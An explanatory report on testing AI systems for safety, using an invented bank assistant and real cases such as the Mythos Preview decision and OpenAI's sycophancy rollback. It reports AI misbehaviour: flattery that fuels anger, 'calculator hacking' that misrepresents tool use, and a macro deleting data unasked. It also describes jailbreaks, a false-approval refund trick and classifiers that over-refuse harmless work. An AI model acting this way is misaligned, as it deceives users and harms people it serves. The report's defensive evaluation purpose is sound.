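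As a rough guide, Anthropic advises grant applicants to use at least 100 distinct items for complicated tests with long conversations and at least 1,000 for simpler single-message tests. By the rule of three, finding no failures at those sizes would still be consistent with failure rates of up to 3% and 0.3%, respectively. The bank's 60 conversations with a suicidal customer are fewer than even the lower minimum of 100.

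These limits apply only to attempts like the ones the testers made. Suppose all 300 of the bank's doctored invoices are typed in English, and the assistant never pays out. The result supports a limit of 1% for typed English invoices but no limit for photographs of handwritten receipts, which might work every time.

Similar attempts also raise the limit. If the ten wordings of each of the plan's 30 goals tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 30 independent attempts than to 300, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%. The correct limit is probably between the two.

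If the judge catches only half of the real successes, finding none in 300 attempts is about as strong evidence as finding none in 150 with a perfect judge, so the upper limit on the success rate doubles to 2%.

### Refusals and long conversations

Careful counting doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company admits that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. Its recommendations come from its own experience building such tests.

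Refusal rates alone are not a reliable measure, since they reward over-refusal. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic says declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure". The company also says that a flat refusal is rarely the right answer to requests about biology and cybersecurity. A model should help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the operational details that could enable harm.

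A judge that follows this advice needs more than two verdicts. For the bank's suicidal customer, it should distinguish a harmful reply, a good reply and an unhelpful refusal. The bank can then report the rates of harmful replies and unhelpful refusals separately, so that a fall in one doesn't hide a rise in the other.

Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question sounds harmless, and the intention to target vulnerable people becomes clear only from the whole exchange. In Anthropic's method, one model plays the user and reacts to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

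Counting a conversation as failed if any reply is bad seems the right standard for safety, since a good first answer does not make up for a dangerous fifth one. But it makes the failure rate depend on length. If every reply has an independent 1% chance of being bad, about 5% of conversations with five replies fail, compared with about 22% of those with 25 replies, even though the model is no worse in the longer ones. Two companies therefore can't compare their shares of failed conversations unless the conversations were about equally long, and the bank should give the number of replies next to the rate.

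Simulating users with a model introduces further errors, because the model may not write as a frightened or confused customer would. In its guidance for grant applicants, Anthropic asks researchers to explain how simulated behaviour might differ from real behaviour and to check it against real use where they can.

Ryan reports that scores can also change with the order of answer options and with whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. A model may recognise test questions that were in its training data, so Anthropic recommends fresh and varied questions. For developers who can't do everything, it prioritises defining what to measure before testing, checking AI judges against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise.

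The bank's 600 attempts suggest that, of these three, checking the judge deserves the most money. An uncertainty range around the bank's 6% would have run from 4% to 8%, but the true figure was close to 1%.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three limits how common an unseen failure can be, but it can't be used to predict whether one will appear among 5 million requests a week. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this from a much smaller test. Each request has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour, which the paper calls its elicitation probability, and testers can measure this even when it is small. Sending a request once shows only whether it failed that time, so a request that fails 1 time in 5,000 will almost always look safe.

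Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and these grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies under fairly general conditions that the largest values follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the score of the worst request among n rises in a straight line with log n. The researchers therefore take the ten highest scores in the test, fit a straight line and extend it to the number of requests expected in real use.

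In the bank example, suppose that the worst of 100 requests typically fails 1 time in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 fails 1 time in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of the failure probability goes from −4 to −3, so its magnitude shrinks by a quarter. Along the straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

| Number of requests | Failure probability of the worst one |
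|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |
| 5 million | 9.2% |

If the bank sent each of its 1,000 test requests once, they would almost certainly all pass. But a normal week is forecast to include a request that fails about 1 time in 11, and anyone who found that request could exploit it within minutes.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers measured how likely several Claude models of the time were to give a specific harmful answer. With this many requests, they could forecast from a few hundred and check the forecast against many thousands. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

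For the single worst request, across test sizes from 100 to 1,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. Those misses presumably mostly involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones. Overestimates are better for safety, because an underestimate would give a developer false confidence.

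The total risk can be high even when no single request is especially dangerous. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 86%. Patching a few requests would do little in that case, because all of them are equally likely to fail.

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to models' behavior. A model wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those developers use to adapt a model to a job, such as health assistant. The researchers then used multiple-choice questions to test whether any of them led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to seek power or avoid being switched off. The forecasts of the worst case were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But the multiple-choice format matters, as Anthropic's later advice makes clear, and the researchers acknowledge that such answers may not match what a model does in a more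 open situation.

The forecasts can help a testing team with a fixed budget choose between a cheap attacking model that can write many requests and an expensive one that writes fewer but better ones. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often correct. When the two options differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

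The number of answers needed limits how the bank could use this method. To measure a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition, it would have to send a request at least 10,000 times. Doing so for 1,000 requests would take 10 million answers, twice its weekly traffic. Jones and colleagues avoided most of this sampling by reading the probability of a chosen answer directly from the model, which is harder when a harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, their forecasts from repeated sampling of whether the worst request would fail more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. They suggest that testers could save effort by stopping early on requests that show no sign of failing, since only the ten highest scores matter.

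The researchers tested forecasts over increases of at most about a thousandfold. Going from 2,000 test requests to the bank's 5 million is a 2,500-fold increase, somewhat beyond that range, and a year's traffic would be about 130,000 times the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but this is expensive to check, and a small error in the slope of the line causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended.

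The forecasts also assume that real requests resemble the test requests and differ only in number. The bank could roughly meet this condition for ordinary customers by drawing its test requests from a staff pilot or last month's traffic. It could not do so for a fraudster who changes his approach after each refusal, and Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt. Testers can instead search directly for the worst case, but they may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones by looking at the wrong kind of request. The bank would do well to use forecasts for accidental failures and have its own testers pose as attackers to check for fraud.

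## Fixing, retesting and deciding on release

About 1.2% of the attempts to get an undeserved refund from the invented bank's assistant succeeded. Suppose all the successes came from one wording that works 35% of the time, in which the customer claims a branch manager has already approved the refund. The bank has to decide how serious the fault is and what to change, then test whether the change worked.

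### Rating a finding

An engineer who did not help find the attack should first reproduce it from the tester's record. She then removes one detail at a time until the attack stops working. If the assistant still pays when she drops the manager's name, but not when she drops the claim of approval, it is accepting a customer's claim that only the bank's records can confirm. Any false claim of approval might then work, and blocking this one sentence would leave most of the fault in place.

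The urgency of fixing a fault depends on how much an attacker gains from it and how easily other people can repeat the attack. A trick that gains $40 and takes an expert a week can wait, but one that gains $2,000 and works when pasted from a forum needs fixing immediately.

AI companies have no agreed scale for rating how serious a finding is. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors may raise the level, for instance when no quick repair exists, but may not lower it. If the jailbreak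 gives an attacker nothing new, scoring stops and the finding is informational.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have rated as serious, but the same jailbreak rates zero today because every scanner detects it.

As models everywhere improve at hacking, the same jailbreak therefore rates lower on the scale, even though more people can now do the damage. Anthropic responds that once many widely available models can find a flaw, another model that finds it helps defenders more than attackers. That seems right for finding flaws but less clearly right for writing the attack code.

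0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation* instead proposes scoring a jailbreak by how many models and vendors it affects and how easily someone can apply it to a new target. A jailbreak that works on ten companies' models but yields only information available through a search engine would score high for reach on 0din's measure and zero on Anthropic's.

Neither scale was designed for the bank, and Anthropic leaves fraud out of the scope of its hacking safeguards. The bank can still rate separately what an attacker gains from a success and how fast the method could spread. The refund trick needs no skill, so its rating depends mostly on who knows about it, and the bank should rate it again the day someone posts it online.

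### Choosing a fix

| Fix | At the bank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's supplier trains it to distrust claims of approval | Slow, and the bank can't do it alone; the model may learn the wording and miss the idea |
| Filter | A classifier blocks messages that claim an approval the records don't show | Attackers reword the claim; honest customers get blocked |
| Narrower permission | The payment system limits what the refund tool can pay | Honest customers with large claims wait for staff |
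| Withdrawing a feature | The assistant takes refund requests and staff pay them | The bank loses most of what it built the tool for |

A sensible order is to withdraw the feature today, narrow the permission this week, and work on the filter and the training after that.

Developers of general models use filters more often, because a general model has no single refund tool to restrict. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic had to fix a filter under unusual pressure in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls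 that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic first tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new filter makes work harder for ordinary programmers because, as The Decoder also reported, it rejects harmless coding tasks more often. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. To reduce the disruption, it tells the user about the block and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

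Anthropic says a jailbreak that gave attackers almost nothing new led to a worldwide shutdown of two models for more than two weeks. The company argues that an agreed severity scale would prevent such disproportionate responses. It may be right, but it has an obvious interest in a scale that would have rated this finding near the bottom.

### Why replaying the old attack is not enough

The 99% figure measures how well the classifier stops only the attack Anthropic trained it on. Attacks that other people devised are better evidence. Anthropic says government testers at CAISI tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, and FAR.AI's search in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

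The bank should still replay the old wording, because this takes little effort and a single successful attack would show that the fix had failed. If the fix had done nothing, 20 replays would all fail only about 1 time in 5,500. The bank should then add the wording to a collection that a program reruns after every change, since a later update can bring an old fault back.

But a filter that had only memorised the sentence would pass this test. Attackers change their approach when they are blocked, and Nasr and colleagues did the same to get past most of the 12 defences they retested. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and checked every apparent success a second time. Most of the successes that remained came from attacks that adapted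 and tried again, and a retest that replays a fixed list would miss most of these.

The bank therefore tells its testers exactly how the fix works and gives them 300 new attempts, all of which fail. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, only slightly below the original 1.2%.

The clean result is some evidence that the fix worked. If the fix had done nothing and the rate were still 1.2%, there would be a less than 3% chance of all 300 attempts failing. But if the fix had removed only half the problem, that chance would be about 16%, and half-working fixes are common. The bank also has to report every round. If it keeps patching and retesting while the real rate stays at 0.6%, it has a 59% chance of at least one clean round in five. Publishing only the last round would present a lucky result as evidence of safety.

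The bank needs about 3,000 clean attempts to bring the limit down to 0.1%. Making them by hand, at five minutes each, would take 250 hours. A program could make them overnight, but if the judge wrongly flags 5% of failed attempts, a person would have to read about 150 conversations, which would take another 12 hours or so.

Even at 0.1%, a fraudster whose program makes 10,000 attempts can expect ten successes, or $20,000 at $2,000 each.

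Suppose the payment system refuses to pay any account more than $200 a month in refunds unless a member of staff approves it. For this failure, that limit is more useful than either test. The assistant cannot change it, whatever anyone persuades it to believe, so without staff approval a fraudster who fools the assistant every time gets at most $200 a month from each account he controls. The limit also still applies after the supplier's next model update, when the bank would have to repeat all 3,000 attempts.

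The refund limit has to apply to the monthly total, or an assistant could split one large refund into several small ones. The limit doesn't prevent false promises of a refund, leaked records or a bad answer to a suicidal customer, so the bank still needs the tests for those. Approvals also cost money. If 2,000 legitimate refunds a week exceed the limit and each takes five minutes to approve, the bank needs about four more full-time staff.

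### Checking what the fix broke

Every fix that makes a system stricter risks over-refusal. The bank should run the same set of honest refund requests before and after the change, including the hardest cases, such as customers whose branch manager really did approve the refund. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 6 of 300 honest requests before the fix and 24 afterwards. If customers make 50,000 honest requests a week, the rise from 2% to 8% means the bank wrongly refuses 3,000 more of them each week.

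Developers sometimes choose to block harmless requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". The wider the margin, the further a jailbreak has to go to get anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and acknowledges that this blocks a large fraction of low-risk security work. That is defensible for a model that can find software flaws better than nearly any human expert. The bank has an easier way to limit the damage, so it has much less reason to block honest customers' requests.

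### Setting the bar before the results arrive

Before it sees any test results, the bank should decide which ones would stop the launch. By the time the results come in, it will have spent the money and announced a date, and two failures in 3,000 will look small to everyone making the decision.

For refunds, the rule might require no confirmed payment in 3,000 fresh attempts and no more than 3% wrong refusals of honest requests. For the suicidal customer, one confirmed reply that helps with self-harm should stop the launch. The rule also needs to cover results that narrowly miss the threshold. One successful refund attempt in 3,000 raises the upper limit on the success rate to about 0.16%, and the bank could decide in advance to launch to 1% of customers in that case, with the monthly limit in place.

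Large developers put such rules in published policies. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Earlier versions set a yes-or-no threshold for each dangerous capability and required a fixed set of protections for any model that crossed one. The third version, from February 2026, keeps thresholds but puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports every few months, covering all its models and their protections.

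Anthropic made the change because Mythos Preview reached the top score on many of the tests that could once have ruled out a danger. The company had to rely instead on trends and its own staff's impressions, which it describes as "inherently subjective". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, said the new policy drops the commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic cannot show that the risk is under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary flexibility in an exchange reprinted by the newsletter thezvi. Both can be right, because a threshold is useless if no available test can measure it, but a policy flexible enough to deal with that problem could also permit almost anything.

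### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview and announced that it would not make the model generally available. This was the first time it had published a system card for a model without releasing the model generally.

Mythos Preview's hacking ability was the deciding factor. It solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from a public hacking benchmark, on all ten tries, so the benchmark could no longer measure its ability. A test on Firefox 147 was more informative. The model received a set of known crashes and had to turn one into a working attack, with some of the browser's usual defences absent. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had managed this kind of task twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it very reliably. Nearly all its successes used the same two bugs, but it still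 beat the older models when the researchers removed those bugs and reran the test. Working largely by itself, it also found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

In outside testing, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. It failed on a simulated industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox. Anthropic treated these results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

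Mythos Preview's conduct also worried Anthropic. The company found it the best-behaved model it had trained by nearly every measure, but also probably the one that posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour. Anthropic compares it to a skilled mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because they hire the expert for harder climbs. Before letting its staff use an early version widely in February, the company held its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour.

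Anthropic gave access to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and Anthropic added more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms restricted them to security work. Anthropic monitored their use for misuse but did not block flagged requests, since much of what a defender asks for looks like an attack. It argued that the work was urgent because such capabilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations.

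Anthropic notes in the system card that its release decision did not stem from its scaling policy, and its overall finding was that catastrophic risks remained low. That finding covers known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned models, and automated research, but not hacking. The decision therefore rested on hacking ability, for which the company had set no threshold in advance.

This is a good argument for leaving room for judgement, since a company that followed its thresholds mechanically could have released the model. But that discretion is also a risk, because it lets a company release a model it had chosen to withhold. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient, the company was selling a public version, Fable 5. Anthropic says the safeguards had improved.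 In the month before launch it doubled the number of people working on them, and outside testers then spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

Amodei says Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead over rivals because of the delay. The delay also led to a lasting division in who can use the full model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the arrangement for the version released in November: vetted organisations get the full model, and everyone else gets Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards.

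### Do the tests support the decisions?

Feffer and colleagues' worry that red teaming can become "security theater" applies most strongly to release decisions. A fair way to judge whether testing is theater is to ask whether any result could have changed the decision. The testing of Mythos Preview meets this standard, since its results kept a valuable product off the market.

Testing a safeguard gives false assurance if the safeguard isn't switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case, drawing on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. Red teamers could have attacked those classifiers every day for those eleven months without noticing the lapse. Anthropic disclosed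 the lapse itself, which is the best argument for risk reports that cover operations as well as models.

A second complaint, common by 2025, is that companies publish worrying scores and then call the model safe without explaining why the scores support that conclusion. OpenAI wrote that its models lacked dangerous hacking ability because they did not do well enough on professional-level challenges, but one of its systems had solved 70% of them, and the company did not say what score would have changed its mind. The way a score is calculated can also change what readers conclude about a model. Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then at about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

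The most useful response in 2026 has been to let outsiders check the reasoning. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, found the evidence "generally clearly represented". In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the same model posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied on a small, coarsely worded staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. The critics had described a similar problem, in which a claim was probably true but the published evidence didn't establish it.

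NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that in November, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, METR judged that the company's public August risk report "overall understates" how fast its work was accelerating. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that much of the speed-up came from AI itself.

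These reviews have limits. Anthropic removed details from the November report, and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment for its work but depends on the companies for access and computing. Outside review also remains at the company's discretion. As thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the August report but had not done so. METR has tried to extend the practice beyond one company. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

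The most serious objection applies even when the report is honest. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower limit on what a system can do but never an upper one. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a standard test. Another team then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

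To assess the risk of misuse, testers need only be better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do. This is possible in principle if the developer keeps the model secure and gives testers versions that attackers can't get. To assess the risk from a system acting on its own, testers need to know what it could do if it tried, and people have no reliable way to find that out.

Kaur's calculations show that a skilled campaign's failure to find problems can be strong evidence of safety, so the claim that a failed test is not strong evidence goes a little too far if taken literally.

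In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers list and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims, such as that they considered every route to harm and drew out the model's full ability. Outside experts would review the justifications, and regulators would halt development if the justifications were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, so the rule might stop most frontier work. Whether that counts against the proposal depends on how dangerous one thinks the work is. Disclosing the assumptions would be useful even to someone who rejects the halt, since METR's complaints about the staff survey concerned this kind of unstated assumption.

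The bank could write such a list in an afternoon. It can't justify the claim that nobody can talk the assistant into a bad refund, because it can't be sure its testers thought of every story a fraudster might tell. The claim that nobody can take more than $200 a month from an account's refunds without a staff member's approval depends only on the payment code being correct, which the bank's engineers can check line by line, and on staff not approving false refund requests.

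## Testing after release

The invented bank's seven testers had two weeks with its assistant. After the public launch, customers send it 5 million requests a week, and a fraudster who wants a refund can keep trying for months. The assistant also changes as the supplier updates the model and the bank adds tools. But the bank now has a record of what customers ask and what the assistant does, which it lacked before launch.

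After release, staff can study records of the assistant's use (passive monitoring) or keep attacking it (active probing). Monitoring reveals failures only after they have happened, and probing is limited to the attacks that testers think to try.

Monitoring and testing make each other more useful. Suppose the bank's monitors flag three odd refunds on closed joint accounts, and a tester works out the cause. Engineers can then search the bank's records for every refund that fits, and they find about 400 in the eight weeks since launch. Sixty of them went to one man, whose conversations contain a wording that none of the testers had tried, so the testers add it to their attacks.

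Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes monitoring on a much larger scale. Classifiers check conversations as they happen, and the company can steer the model's reply or, in a few cases, stop it. Other programs summarize each interaction and review an account's summaries together, because some abuse, such as an automated influence campaign, may look harmless one message at a time. Investigators also watch hacker forums and social media for misuse that the programs miss. The bank would need to review each account's conversations together to notice a customer who splits an $800 claim across four of them.

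### Choosing which conversations to read

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 defeats plain reading. If staff read 10,000 random conversations a week, the chance that they meet at least one failure is

1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about one week in ten. By the time they find the first, the assistant will typically have paid some 500 wrong refunds. At five minutes a conversation, the reading would also keep 21 people busy full time.

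Having a model review the conversations does not solve this by itself. If it read all 5 million and wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones, it would raise 50,000 false alarms a week, about a thousand for every real failure.

The bank would find far more failures for the same amount of reading if it read only conversations in which the assistant paid a refund. Suppose the assistant pays 50,000 refunds a week, 50 of them wrong. One in 1,000 of these conversations then contains a failure, so reading 10,000 of them would turn up about ten. Two people reading 1,000 between them would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

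Other filters rely on how the user reacts. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to judge whether ChatGPT caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows without asking whether the user wanted that, and the mistake became apparent only when the user reported losing all their data. In another, ChatGPT polished a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The filter caught it only because the sender sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls fortunate.

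Doubling the rate helps when failures are common, but at the bank it would only raise the chance of finding a wrong refund in a given week from 10% to just under 20%. It would also send the readers to the wrong conversations, because customers are pleased when they receive money the bank doesn't owe them. Complaints have the same bias. Customers complain when the assistant wrongly refuses them but not when it wrongly pays them, so complaints are useful for detecting over-refusal but not fraud.

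A filter on refunds would also miss a dangerous reply to a customer in despair. The bank should therefore keep reading a random sample of conversations. Reading a thousand a week would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any kind of failure that happens at least once in 300 conversations.

All of this reduces customers' privacy somewhat. OpenAI limits its research to users whose settings allow it to use their conversations. That restriction is right, but it may leave out the people with the most sensitive problems.

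### Every update is a new release

The bank can catch some failures before customers meet them by rerunning all its tests after every change. Because it rents its model, it needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep a named version available and announce changes. It should also run a few of the tests every week, in case something changed without notice. If the weekly run compares 20 kinds of failure, each with a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, the bank should expect one false alarm a week and repeat the affected tests before blocking anything.

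An update can pass every test its developer runs and still be bad. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such update in unusual detail. By April 2025 the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each combining many small changes to the model's training. The changes in the April update included a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The new version tried to please people by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

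Before release, the new version generally did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions and no live users. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who chat with each new model said it felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released it based on the offline tests and user trial, despite the staff's concerns.

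The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Testing before release could almost certainly have found the flattery, because it was common and needed no skill to provoke. OpenAI had no release test for it, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at Anthropic had published tests for it in 2023. One simple test is to describe the same quarrel to the model twice, once from each side, and count how often it tells both people they are right. Users noticed the change within a weekend, so running a few hundred such pairs on the old and new versions would probably have shown it too.

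A larger trial with users would not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people tend to like flattery. The same kind of rating had helped to train the update, so OpenAI was partly checking the model against the signal that had caused the problem. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, who were not the problem here.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for flattery to its release process and would block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. The second promise matters more, since there will probably be no test for the next unexpected fault either.

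### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can also try a new model on conversations that people have already had with the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, explains how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off just after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a model then grades them to forecast how often each known kind will occur. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers grade real traffic in the same way to check their forecasts.

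OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests a forecasting method called replay on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about the use of a tool, and compares replay with OpenAI's existing test, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods gave a forecast and the real rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12, and the existing test in 7. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

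Replay also largely avoids evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all of those from traditional test sets.

For GPT-5.4, however, replay did only about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay beat that assumption mainly where the rate had changed a lot, in 8 of 11 cases. "Calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as the researchers had forecast. Replay would have exposed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, so the method can reveal a fault and still misjudge how common it is. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

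The bank could check a supplier's new model by replaying its own customers' conversations. Replaying 300,000 of them would give about a 95% chance of triggering a fault that occurs 1 time in 100,000, and a program can check each refund against the account records. The bank would have to simulate the refund tool so that no money moved. OpenAI did something similar with 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, using a second model to simulate the tools. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and it was wrong 11.6% of the time when the simulation was basic. Its error rate rose to 49.5% once the second model could consult the original files and past tool results. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

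Replay leaves out the bank's worst threats, though. Customers wrote the replayed messages to an earlier model, so the method does not show how a fraudster would adapt to the new one. OpenAI regenerated only one reply per conversation and excluded conversations with attached files, which is the form the bank's fraudulent invoices would take. OpenAI also says that it can't expect to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that red teaming remains necessary.

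Outsiders without access to a company's private conversations can replay public ones instead. OpenAI tried this with roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users volunteered. The forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The public data is still good enough for an independent group to notice a large change in a company's model, if the company lets the group run 100,000 requests.

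### Turning an incident into a test

After a failure in real use, the bank should keep the full record and replace the customer's details with invented ones. An engineer then reduces the case to what caused the failure, as she would with a tester's finding, and writes several variants, along with harmless versions that the assistant should handle normally. The UK AI Security Institute did much the same when it replayed the attack by Mythos 5 with altered evidence.

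Before adding the test to the collection, she should run it on the version that failed. A test built from the joint-account refunds is useless if the faulty assistant passes it, which can easily happen if she has removed an important detail. OpenAI could check a flattery test the same way, because the 25 April version should score badly and the version it restored should score better.

Tests based on incidents accumulate over time, but they cover only past failures. A bank that ran only these tests would be prepared mainly for frauds it had already seen, so part of each testing round should go to attacks not yet seen in real use.

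### Paying outsiders, and protecting them

Some of those attacks will come from people outside the company, which can pay them to report what they find. Software companies have long done this through programs called bug bounties. Jailbreaks don't fit these programs well because developers can seldom fix them the way they fix ordinary bugs, and OpenAI excluded them when it launched its bounty program in 2023.

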